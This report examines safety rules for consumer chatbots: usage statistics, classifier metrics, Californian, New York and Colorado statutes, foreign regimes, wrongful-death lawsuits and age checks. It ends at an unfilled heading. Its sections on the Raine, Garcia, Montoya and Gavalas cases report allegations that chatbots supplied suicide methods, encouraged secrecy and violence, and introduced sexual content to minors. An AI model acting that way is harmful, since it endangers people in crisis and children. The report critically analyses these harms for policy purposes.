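# Safety requirements for consumer AI chatbots: minors, people in crisis and users of many languages

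## Who uses consumer chatbots and where harm can arise

A consumer chatbot is a publicly available program that responds in ordinary language to what people type, say or upload. Its responses come from a large language model, a system trained on enormous amounts of text. Safety requirements are the laws, design rules and monitoring practices that protect users. Three groups need particular care: minors, people in acute distress, and people who write in languages that developers have tested little. The company that runs the chatbot usually cannot tell which users belong to these groups, because it sees only an account and some text.

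Consumer chatbots fall into two broad types. A general assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, takes on any task, from tax questions to cooking. A companion chatbot can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, often in the role of a friend, partner or fictional character. The types overlap, because someone who starts using a general assistant for chemistry homework may be confiding in it every night a few months later, and some legal definitions of a companion chatbot are broad enough to cover general assistants. A chatbot's operator is the company that makes it available to users, whether or not that company built the underlying model.

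### From the model to the product

A consumer chatbot consists of a trained model and other components built on top of it, and any of them can include safeguards. Developers first train the model on text, then on examples and feedback so that it follows instructions and declines certain requests. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that since early 2023 it has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and to respond by expressing sympathy and directing people to help.

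The operator then adds instructions in the system prompt, a text that the model receives before the user's first message and that users normally don't see. Two companies can therefore build very different products on the same model, such as a fractions tutor and a chatbot that plays a devoted romantic partner.

The operator uses separate guard models to check what users send and what the chatbot replies. Many are classifiers, models that assign a message, conversation or account to a category such as "possible suicide risk". OpenAI's classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time, according to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), and the company blocks replies that they identify as going against the model's safety training. A router picks which model answers. When a conversation shows signs of acute distress, OpenAI's router can send it to a model that the company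 considers better suited to such conversations.

Account features form another layer. Memory carries details from one conversation into later ones. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can switch memory off, set quiet hours and receive alerts about possible self-harm. The last layer is human review. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained reviewers who read a flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour, because automated systems can detect a signal but miss the intent behind it. The reviewers can dismiss the flag, escalate the case or, for serious enough violations, ban the account.

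A laboratory test that puts a question to the model alone and grades the answer misses nearly all of this. It may even test the wrong model, since the router can pass a distressed user to a different one. It also omits the context that the product adds, so it would miss any improvement that context brings. For example, safe-response performance in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39% when OpenAI tried giving GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safety summaries drawn from a user's earlier chats.

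Testing a model with single questions can make a product look safer than it is, because such a test would miss two faults that OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025. The first is that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might name a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, then many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. The second is that the company's systems failed to block some content because a classifier underestimated how serious it was.

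### Who uses chatbots, and for what

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has the most detailed recent figures on teenagers. For *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, and their parents, in September and October 2025. Of the teenagers, 64% used chatbots, and about three in ten did so daily. Most of this use was mundane: 57% had searched for information with a chatbot, 54% had sought help with schoolwork and 47% had used one for fun. Fewer had used one for casual conversation (16%) or for emotional support or advice (12%). Parents tend to underestimate their teenagers' use. Only 51% said that their teenager used chatbots, according to CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives*.

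Pew's 12% figure is sensitive to wording. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) cites a nationally representative survey by The Rithm Project in which 18% of American teenagers used AI for "personal and relational support", a phrase that may be broader than Pew's. Pew also asked whether teenagers had ever used a chatbot in this way, so its figure includes both one-time and regular users.

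The pattern is similar among American adults. In February 2026, 42% used chatbots to search for information and one in ten used them for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). The share using them for emotional support was twice as high among adults under 30, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). All of these surveys are American, and Pew's exclude children under 13.

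Chatbot operators can examine conversations directly instead of relying on what people are willing to report in surveys. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, used this approach to produce estimates for three kinds of trouble. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users (Tech.eu, *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*, 2025). The last column below shows each estimate multiplied by that user count.

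| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (wider definition) | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

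In the first row, OpenAI's figure for users covers only explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, although The Daily Aus, an Australian news outlet, described the 1.2 million as users who talk about suicidal ideation. Ideation means thinking about suicide, while planning means having a method, means or time in mind, and clinicians treat planning as a different level of danger. Only the figure for messages includes ideation and implicit signs, so the number of users who mention suicidal thoughts in any form is presumably higher than 1.2 million. The rows also overlap, because one person can show several signs in the same week, so adding them up would count some people more than once.

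OpenAI called these its best current estimates and warned that they might change materially, because such conversations are so rare that even small differences in method change the result. It appears to have published no newer rates, so nobody outside the company can say whether these still hold. The audience had grown to more than 900 million people a week by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At the old rates, that would mean about 1.35 million people a week in each of the first and third rows and 630,000 in the second.

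These estimates give a sense of scale, but they don't show how many people chatbots have harmed. A fault that affected one in a thousand of the users in the first row would reach about 1,200 people every week. But suicidal thoughts, psychosis and mania occur in every population, and any service with 800 million users will have many who were ill before they first used it. To measure harm, researchers would need to know how the same people would have fared without the chatbot, or with a better one. The attachment figure seems most likely to reflect an effect of the product, but lonely people may also seek out chatbots.

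### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) sets out the allegations at length. Many of the safeguards and bills of the following year respond to their case.

According to his parents, Adam began using ChatGPT in September 2024 for help with geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar. By late autumn he was writing to it about anxiety and numbness, and the chatbot, then running the GPT-4o model, discussed these feelings with him without directing him elsewhere. From January 2025, they allege, it gave him information about suicide methods. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign in his room so that someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to, according to their account.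 They also allege that it later offered to help him write a suicide note and, in the last conversation, hours before his death, assessed a photograph of his preparations.

The parents blame the design of the product. ChatGPT's memory was on by default and had recorded that Adam was 16. They allege that OpenAI's guidelines once required an outright refusal on self-harm, that the company replaced this in May 2024 with an instruction to let users "feel heard and understood", and that it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content in February 2025. They also fault the testing. By their reading of a technical document that OpenAI published with GPT-5, GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but 73.5% in conversations of several turns.

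OpenAI replied in November 2025 that the death was "not caused by ChatGPT". According to Claims Journal (2025), its lawyers wrote that the chatbot had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts going back years before he first used it. He had also told it that people around him ignored his cries for help. In a passage of the filing quoted by TechSpot, OpenAI attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse" of the product. The company also argued that he broke terms of service that forbid asking for advice about self-harm and, according to The Decoder, contended that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past warnings. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the original complaint used selected portions of the chats, and said it had given the court the transcripts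 under seal. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and accused OpenAI of blaming Adam for using ChatGPT as the company had programmed it to act.

The two sides disagree more about cause than about events. A chatbot can recommend help a hundred times and still make things worse with other replies, and OpenAI had described something similar in long conversations. According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and Adam 213 times, but these counts don't settle much because a reply that offers a suicide hotline also mentions suicide. The transcripts may not be enough to determine whether different replies would have saved him.

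OpenAI published its account of failing safeguards on the day the parents sued. The following week, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced parental controls and the routing of sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In 2026 Maria Raine testified for two California bills on chatbots and children. *Nation's Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature*, from the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, quoted Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, one of the sponsors, calling the case a warning.

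More families have since sued OpenAI. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated lawsuits against the company, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) shows that liability was still undecided on 1 December 2026. Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits in October. These allege a wider range of harms, including dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, dependency and the collection of children's data without proper consent, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

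### How to read a classifier's results

The Raines also allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. A classifier typically gives each item a score, and the system acts on items that score above a threshold set by the operator. By the Raines' figures, a threshold of 50% would have led the system to act on 181 of the flagged messages, and a threshold of 90% on 23. The final photograph scored 0%, so no useful threshold would have caught it. A score also has no effect unless the operator connects it to a response, and the parents complain that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

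Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 conversations, and the user is at risk in 50 of them. It flags 100 conversations, 40 correctly and 60 incorrectly. Its sensitivity, which engineers often call recall, is the share of true cases it catches, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Its specificity is the share of non-cases it correctly leaves unflagged, here 890 out of 950, or about 94%. Its precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here only 40 out of 100, or 40%.

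If the operator lowers the threshold, the classifier flags 200 conversations and catches 45 of the 50 true cases. Sensitivity rises to 90%, but specificity drops to about 84% and precision to 22.5%, so more than three in four flagged conversations involve someone who was not at risk. OpenAI says its own monitoring has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. The trade-off gets worse as true cases become rarer, and in ordinary traffic they are far rarer than the one in twenty in this example.

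Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, does not show how many at-risk users a classifier misses. The *First Amended Complaint* cites OpenAI documentation stating that the company's moderation system detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. But if 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, a classifier that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.85% of users.

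## What statutes and courts require

American chatbot statutes require operators to have a procedure for users in danger, to tell people that they are talking to a machine and, increasingly, to identify users under 18 and treat them differently. They set no minimum sensitivity or precision for the classifiers that look for users in danger. Nearly all of this law comes from the states. State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), while Congress has yet to enact one.

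California has two chatbot statutes. SB 243 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. Colorado enacted its law, HB 26-1263, in May 2026. New York enacted a first law on companion chatbots in 2025 and a second, S9051B, on 28 October 2026.

| Law | Chatbots it covers | When the rules for minors apply | Main duties | Who enforces it |
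|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, in force | Human-like chatbots able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | The operator knows that the user is a minor | AI notice, published suicide protocol and yearly reports; for known minors, break reminders and limits on sexual content | Injured users, who can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| California Adam's Law, mostly from 1 July 2027 | Same definition | The operator finds the user to be a minor, or protects everyone | Risk assessment, protective defaults, parental controls, crisis protocol, independent audit | Public prosecutors; harmed children and their parents |
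| New York S9051B, from 1 January 2027 | Generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in ordinary language | The user is a minor, or the operator has not checked | Withhold twelve features | Attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation |
| Colorado HB 26-1263, from 1 January 2027 | Public AI services that primarily simulate human conversation | The operator must estimate age; the duties follow once it knows | AI notice, suicide protocol and yearly reports; for minors, no rewards for engagement and measures against sexual content and emotional dependence | Mainly the attorney general |

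New York's start date could still change. The bill text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives 1 January 2027. Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) and LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* report the same date. But a blog post, Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), mentions both an approval memo listed with the bill and a news report of a June start. New York's governors sometimes sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will amend it the following year.

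### Which products the definitions cover

Suppose a general assistant is available on the web and as an app. It explains chemistry homework, drafts emails, remembers earlier chats and discusses a break-up if the user brings one up. Its maker has never called it a companion.

California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) covers AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses, are "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. The definition depends on what the chatbot can do, regardless of what its maker intended. Eichen and Leong (2026), in a law firm's analysis titled *Adam's Law*, conclude that it is likely to capture some general-purpose chatbots.

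The assistant would struggle to qualify for California's exemptions. SB 243 exempts bots used only for customer service, a company's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance. The assistant does some of this work, but it also discusses break-ups, so it isn't used only for these purposes. SB 243 also exempts some stand-alone voice assistants, and video game characters that can't discuss mental health, self-harm, sexually explicit conduct or anything else unrelated to the game. Adam's Law keeps these exemptions and adds two, for colleges that offer a chatbot only for education and for employers that offer one only to staff.

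If the operator removed the assistant's memory, it could argue that the California laws don't apply, because a chatbot that forgets everything can't sustain a relationship. That argument wouldn't help in New York, where the definition requires only a generative AI system with a natural-language interface and "ongoing, adaptive responses". New York exempts chatbots offered solely for customer service, for a business's internal use, or for "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance". To be exempt, a customer-service or technical chatbot must also be unable to respond on other topics.

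Even a tutoring chatbot limited to fractions might not be exempt, unless a court counts tutoring as research or technical assistance. In May 2026 the Business Council, a New York employers' group, warned in *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026) that an earlier version of the bill would cover educational and general-purpose tools and effectively ban minors from them. The enacted version doesn't ban minors from any chatbot. A 15-year-old can still get help with chemistry if the chatbot withholds the twelve features. The dispute is about whether a developer can reliably remove those features from a general-purpose model.

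Colorado's definition leaves a little more room for argument. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) describes a publicly accessible system that "primarily simulates human conversation". The operator could argue that the assistant's primary function is getting work done. But people use the assistant by conversing with it, and Eichen and Leong read the law as covering any publicly available conversational AI service.

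### When an operator has to treat a user as a minor

Under SB 243, the rules for minors apply only if the operator knows that a user is a minor, so an operator that never asks can avoid most of them. Adam's Law prevents this by requiring operators either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children, according to the enacted text published by CalMatters (2026), a Californian news organisation. For app users, the age will usually come from a signal sent by the phone's operating system or app store. For web users, the operator will need some other age check.

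Few makers of general assistants are likely to apply the protections for minors to every user, because adults would then start with memory and notifications off and with limits of one hour per session and two hours per day. The operator could lift these restrictions only once it actually knew that a user was an adult. A company can also exclude minors. It then has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so, but it avoids the risk assessment, the parental controls and the audit. This may be the cheapest way for a small operator to comply.

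Under New York's ban, an operator may offer the twelve features only if the user is not a known minor and the operator has used a permitted method to establish this. An operator that never checked therefore cannot defend itself by saying it did not know the user was a minor. Until the attorney general's rules on age checks take effect, operators can accept a user's own statement of age only if the user says they are a minor. Operators must offer more than one method, including at least one that either does not require government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator, and must delete the data immediately after the check.

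Colorado takes a middle course. Operators must use commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods to estimate a user's age, but the special duties apply only when they know the user is a minor.

California also seems to have left a six-month gap in its rules for minors. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, apparently from 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements start on 1 July. In between, operators would still need a suicide protocol and would already have to determine users' ages, but no Californian statute seems to require them to remind minors every three hours to take a break, as SB 243 did.

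### What operators have to do for people in crisis

These laws protect adults in crisis much less than they protect children. SB 243 prohibits operators from letting a chatbot engage with anyone unless they maintain a protocol for keeping it from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or text line, and operators must publish its details on their websites.

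New York had a similar rule first, in a separate law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in 2025 as part of the state budget. It requires companion platforms to identify users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, refer them to a crisis service and keep reminding users that they are not talking to a human (Pluribus News' *N.Y. enacts companion chatbot guardrails*). S9051B leaves that law in place. Colorado will also require a crisis referral. For adults, none of the three states requires the operator to go beyond a referral by putting a human on the line or contacting the emergency services.

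Adam's Law requires more for children. If the operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of two things. It can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, if this doesn't risk serious harm to the child, and tell the child it is doing so. Or it can offer the child a quick, direct connection to the American crisis line 988 or an equivalent service. *A Victory for Children*, a California State Senate press release from the bill's sponsors, lists notice to a parent among the requirements, but the statute lets the operator choose the helpline instead if no serious self-harm has occurred yet.

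The operator has no choice if it knows from a child's conversations that the child has died or seriously self-harmed. It must then notify a parent if practicable, unless it has already done so, and keep for at least three years any conversation that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of it. These records may matter a great deal to families who later sue, because transcripts are often the main evidence.

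### Protective defaults and forbidden replies

From July 2027, Californian operators that admit children must assess the risks of each new or substantially modified chatbot before release. The assessment covers physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination. Operators must also describe how they tested for these harms, justify any decision to rely on public benchmarks alone, and take reasonable steps against the risks they find.

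A child's account will start with four settings that only a parent with a linked account can change: no memory across conversations, no push notifications, a one-hour limit on each session and a two-hour daily limit across the operator's companion chatbots. For users aged 16 and 17, saved chats count as memory only if the operator uses them to build lasting profiles. Parents must also be able to shut off access for a child under 16. The operator may not sell a child's personal information or use it to target advertising in a chat.

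Adam's Law then lists fourteen kinds of behaviour that an operator must take reasonable measures to prevent, from encouraging self-harm to simulating romantic interest in the child. New York's list of twelve overlaps with it heavily. S9051B bars a covered chatbot from the following:

- suggesting that it is human, alive or feels human emotions
- claiming a personal or professional relationship with the user, or acting as an authority figure
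- offering personal opinions or making emotional appeals
- engaging in flattery or sycophancy
- raising the user's emotions without a prompt
- using health or personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session
- deceiving minors about its mechanical, non-sentient nature
- any other feature that simulates companionship or deceives minors, if the attorney general adds it by regulation
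- promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
- encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professionals and trusted adults
- putting engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails
- producing or facilitating sexually explicit material

California and New York both restrict flattery, but in different ways. California asks companies to take reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", so a company that tested and corrected its model could defend an occasional lapse. New York bars features that produce flattery "at any point" in an interaction. Read literally, New York's rule could prohibit a chatbot from telling a teenager that her mediocre essay is wonderful.

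Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, told Levy that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined. Gluck asked where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". By 30 October, Bot Mutiny had found no regulation or court decision that answered such questions.

New York's memory rule could also make chatbots less safe. OpenAI improved its model's responses in suicide and self-harm cases by giving the model safety summaries of earlier chats. S9051B's ban on using health information from a previous session has no exception for safety, so an operator that used such summaries with a minor in New York might break the law. California avoids this problem because its definition of memory excludes information necessary for a child's safety. New York's ban on unprompted questions about emotions might similarly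 discourage operators from letting a chatbot ask a withdrawn teenager how he is feeling, unless a court treats the question as a direct response to something he wrote.

### Reports, audits and penalties

California's SB 243 will produce the first regular official figures on chatbots and suicide. From 1 July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots issued and what protocols they use, and the office will post the data online. Colorado will require yearly reports to its Department of Law from the same date, and the department must also publish them, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Conversational AI Service Operator Requirements* (2026).

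A count of referrals leaves out the people the system missed. If one operator reports twice as many referrals as another, it may have more users in distress, a lower threshold for referral or more users overall. SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but it doesn't require operators to report sensitivity or precision.

The audits under Adam's Law should reveal more. An outside auditor will examine whether the operator follows the policies the law requires and describe the tests run on the operator's safeguards. The lead auditor must sign under penalty of perjury. The operator may pay the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the result. The first audit is due by 1 January 2029 or before the operator's first public release, whichever is later, and further audits are due every two years. An update that raises the risk to children needs its own audit before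 release.

The operator sends a summary of the audit report to the attorney general and posts a shorter one online. The attorney general can demand the full report only for cause and must keep it confidential. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. The act contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on the outcome of another bill, AB 1405. Because the law sets no minimum performance, an operator could pass a procedural audit with a classifier that fails to identify many children.

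California prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A company whose negligence led to one violation for each of 1,000 children could owe up to $5 million in California, and up to $25 million in New York if courts there counted each child as a separate violation. New York's attorney general can also seek damages, the surrender of profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it.

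The states differ most over whether families can sue. SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Adam's Law lets a child sue only for actual harm, which for an emotional injury means serious distress, and only over some of the law's requirements, such as those on the crisis protocol, default settings and forbidden behaviour. S9051B originally let injured users seek punitive damages, according to Bot Mutiny, but the enacted version leaves enforcement to the attorney general. In an earlier fiscal note, *Conversational AI Service Operator Requirements*, Colorado's Legislative Council Staff also assumed that the attorney general would handle most cases.

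### Company influence and the bills in Congress

Exemptions and enforcement clauses have attracted intense lobbying. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) found that the technology industry had heavy input into many state bills. It reported that some of those enacted in 2026 exempt the majority of the most popular chatbots. Several states modelled their bills on SB 243, which consumer advocates regard as friendly to industry.

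In March, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All resembled a law Oregon had just passed, but they limited lawsuits and narrowly defined when an operator must treat someone as a minor. Every bill except Georgia's also exempted chatbots built into another service, an exemption that might have covered Google and Meta. Google backed the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii.

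The similar wording suggests coordination but doesn't prove that Google wrote all six. A lobbyist for the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, told Transformer that he had seen no model bill, though he said Google had been consistent about what it wanted. Outside groups commonly help draft bills on the other side too. Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed New York's bill with the state attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*.

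The US House of Representatives passed a package of children's online safety bills on 29 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). In August, a Senate committee advanced four proposals on subjects including addictive design and chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) identified a duty of care, a general obligation to take reasonable steps against harm, as one difference between the rival plans for social media.

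Two Senate bills deal specifically with chatbots. The CHATBOT Act, from Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, would require AI companies to build "family accounts" that let parents control a child's use (Axios, *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts*, 2026). The SAFE KIDS Act, which John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced in June, would set up a federal framework for child safety, privacy and parental control (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026).

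None of these bills is law, so none overrides the state statutes today. A final act could leave stricter state rules in force or override them, which could undo most of Adam's Law. President Donald Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, and in a December 2025 executive order he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he directed officials preparing a proposal for Congress not to recommend overriding state child-safety laws, but that instruction doesn't bind Congress.

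### Duties outside the United States

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems, including chatbots, that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour, or aims to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A companion chatbot that pressed lonely 13-year-olds into harmful spending might be banned, but one that only flattered them probably wouldn't be. Article 50, which took effect for chatbots in August 2026, requires providers to make clear that the user is dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. Neither article requires a suicide protocol like California's.

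Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 predates most chatbot regulation, and whether it covers a chatbot depends on how the service works. Ofcom, the regulator, explained in November 2024 that the act covers sites where users share chatbots or AI-generated content with one another, and AI tools that search several websites. Covered services that children are likely to use must shield them from pornography and from content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. A chatbot that talks to one person at a time and doesn't search the web can fall outside these rules. In February 2026 the government announced that it would bring all chatbots under the act's duties on illegal content.

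Australia's eSafety Commissioner registered industry codes in September 2025 that took effect for companion chatbots in March 2026. The codes require services that can produce sexual, self-harm, suicide or disordered-eating material to keep it from minors, including through age checks. Breaches carry penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

China regulates human-like AI services as a separate category, under interim measures that took effect in July 2026. The measures prohibit virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors and require a guardian's consent before a child under 14 uses a human-like service. New York also restricts simulated relationships with minors, but it defines the services it covers much more broadly, so that they include general assistants.

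### Lawsuits over deaths and injuries

The American lawsuits rest mostly on older law. NPR counted at least 75 suits in federal and state courts over alleged harm from chatbots, many of them involving children. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* sets out the usual theories:

- **Design defect:** the chatbot's design made it unreasonably dangerous, and it caused injury when people used it as intended.
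- **Failure to warn:** the developer knew of risks, especially to minors, but didn't disclose them to users or parents.
- **Negligence:** the harm was foreseeable, and the company released the chatbot without adequate testing or guardrails.
- **Deceptive practices:** the company marketed the chatbot as safe or suitable for children while concealing material risks.

Design-defect claims appeal to plaintiffs because liability is strict, so they needn't prove carelessness. In California they can show either that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that its design caused the injury, in which case the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Memory, for example, helps a student resume earlier work, but the Raines believe it helped make ChatGPT dangerous to their son. Before applying either test, a court has to accept that a chatbot is a product.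 Product law developed around physical goods, and courts have been reluctant to apply it to words and ideas.

The most important early ruling came in May 2025, when Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of a suit against Character.AI proceed. Megan Garcia had sued the company, whose users create and talk to AI characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024, alleging that a chatbot had exploited and sexually groomed him. Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed.

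At that stage of the case, Judge Conway declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, which left the question open. *AI Preemption Takes Center Stage, AI Chatbots Under Fire*, a newsletter from the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, went further than the ruling by announcing that she had rejected the claim that chatbots have free speech rights. Conway also had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true, as judges do when a defendant asks for an early dismissal, so she made no finding about what caused Sewell's death.

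Garcia's suit never reached a jury. In January 2026 Character.AI settled it and several others, including one from the family of Juliana Montoya, who died by suicide at 13 in November 2023. Police had analysed Juliana's phone, and NPR reported that the chat logs showed chatbots introducing sexual content she hadn't invited. Her mother, Cynthia Montoya, called this "extreme sexual abuse". The settlement left open whether the company was legally responsible for Juliana's death.

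Families of adults are suing too. In March 2026 the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man, sued Google over his suicide in October 2025. They allege that Gemini encouraged him to commit mass violence and later to take his own life. Google replied that "AI models are not perfect" and that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline. OpenAI relies on similar referrals in the Raine case. Such referrals can support an argument that the company took reasonable care, but a jury would have to weigh them against everything else the chatbot wrote.

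Most of the pending claims against OpenAI may depend on how California's courts handle causation. The 33 suits in San Francisco are part of a coordinated proceeding, in which one judge manages cases that share questions of fact or law. This avoids conflicting rulings on matters such as whether ChatGPT is a product and which internal documents OpenAI has to hand over. Each family still has to prove that the chatbot helped cause the family's loss, because the proceeding is not a class action. Courts have often treated suicide as an independent act for which the defendant is not responsible, but they have made exceptions, particularly where the defendant could foresee the suicide.

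OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT also depends on foreseeability. Under California law, misuse defeats a product claim only if it was so unusual that the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. A jury can still reduce damages for a user's share of the fault. The families can point out that OpenAI had trained its models to handle conversations about self-harm since 2023, which suggests it expected them. OpenAI can reply that it foresaw the danger and took precautions.

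The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 may have an easier task on this point. According to Levy, they allege that the company broke consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. A state can generally win a deception claim by proving that a company's statements were likely to mislead consumers, without proving why a particular person died.

SB 243 and Adam's Law both provide that their duties add to those under other laws, so an operator that complies can still face a negligence suit. If an operator violates either statute, a family may be able to use the violation as evidence of negligence. The Raine, Garcia, Montoya and Gavalas families can't, because all four deaths occurred before SB 243 took effect.

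## Finding out whether a user is a minor

Chatbot laws in California, New York and Colorado all push operators to find out which users are under 18. Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age or age bracket. More reliable methods usually need more sensitive data, so operators often start with a method that needs less and ask for a selfie or a document only when the result is in doubt.

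| Method | What goes in | What the operator gets | Main weakness | Data exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A birth date or age the user types | A claimed age | Children can lie | Birth date or age |
| Device or app-store signal | An age entered when someone set up the device or account | An age bracket | The entry may be false, or someone else may be using the device | The bracket; the device or store company holds more |
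| Age prediction | Behaviour and account data | An estimate of whether the user is a minor | It misses some minors and restricts some adults | Patterns of use and topics of conversation |
| Facial age estimation | A selfie | An estimated age, or a pass or fail | Errors of several years | An image of the face |
| Identity document | A photo of the document, often with a selfie | A checked birth date | Forged or borrowed documents; adults without any | Name, face and birth date |
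| Cryptographic proof | A digital credential from a trusted issuer | An answer such as "over 18" | Few people have one; adults can lend theirs | Very little to the operator |

### Self-declared ages and device signals

OpenAI asks people for their age when they create a ChatGPT account. To test ChatGPT for its report *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the Youth AI Safety Institute registered accounts with ages from 13 to 19, and OpenAI never asked for proof. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, the campaign group that helped develop New York's law.

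Self-declaration works for teenagers who answer honestly. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 automatically gets the restricted version launched in August 2026. But tighter restrictions give teenagers more reason to enter a false birth year.

A phone's operating system or app store can give apps an age that someone entered earlier. Apple's Declared Age Range feature, introduced in 2025, lets an app request a user's age bracket without receiving the birth date. From 2027, California's Digital Age Assurance Act will require operating systems to collect an age at setup and send apps one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult.

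The act doesn't require anyone to check the age entered at setup, so the signal is still self-declared. It may be more accurate, though, because the person setting up a child's phone is often a parent with no reason to lie. It fails if the child sets up the phone alone or inherits one that still has a parent's account on it. A chatbot that someone opens in a web browser may get no signal.

### Identity documents and cryptographic proofs

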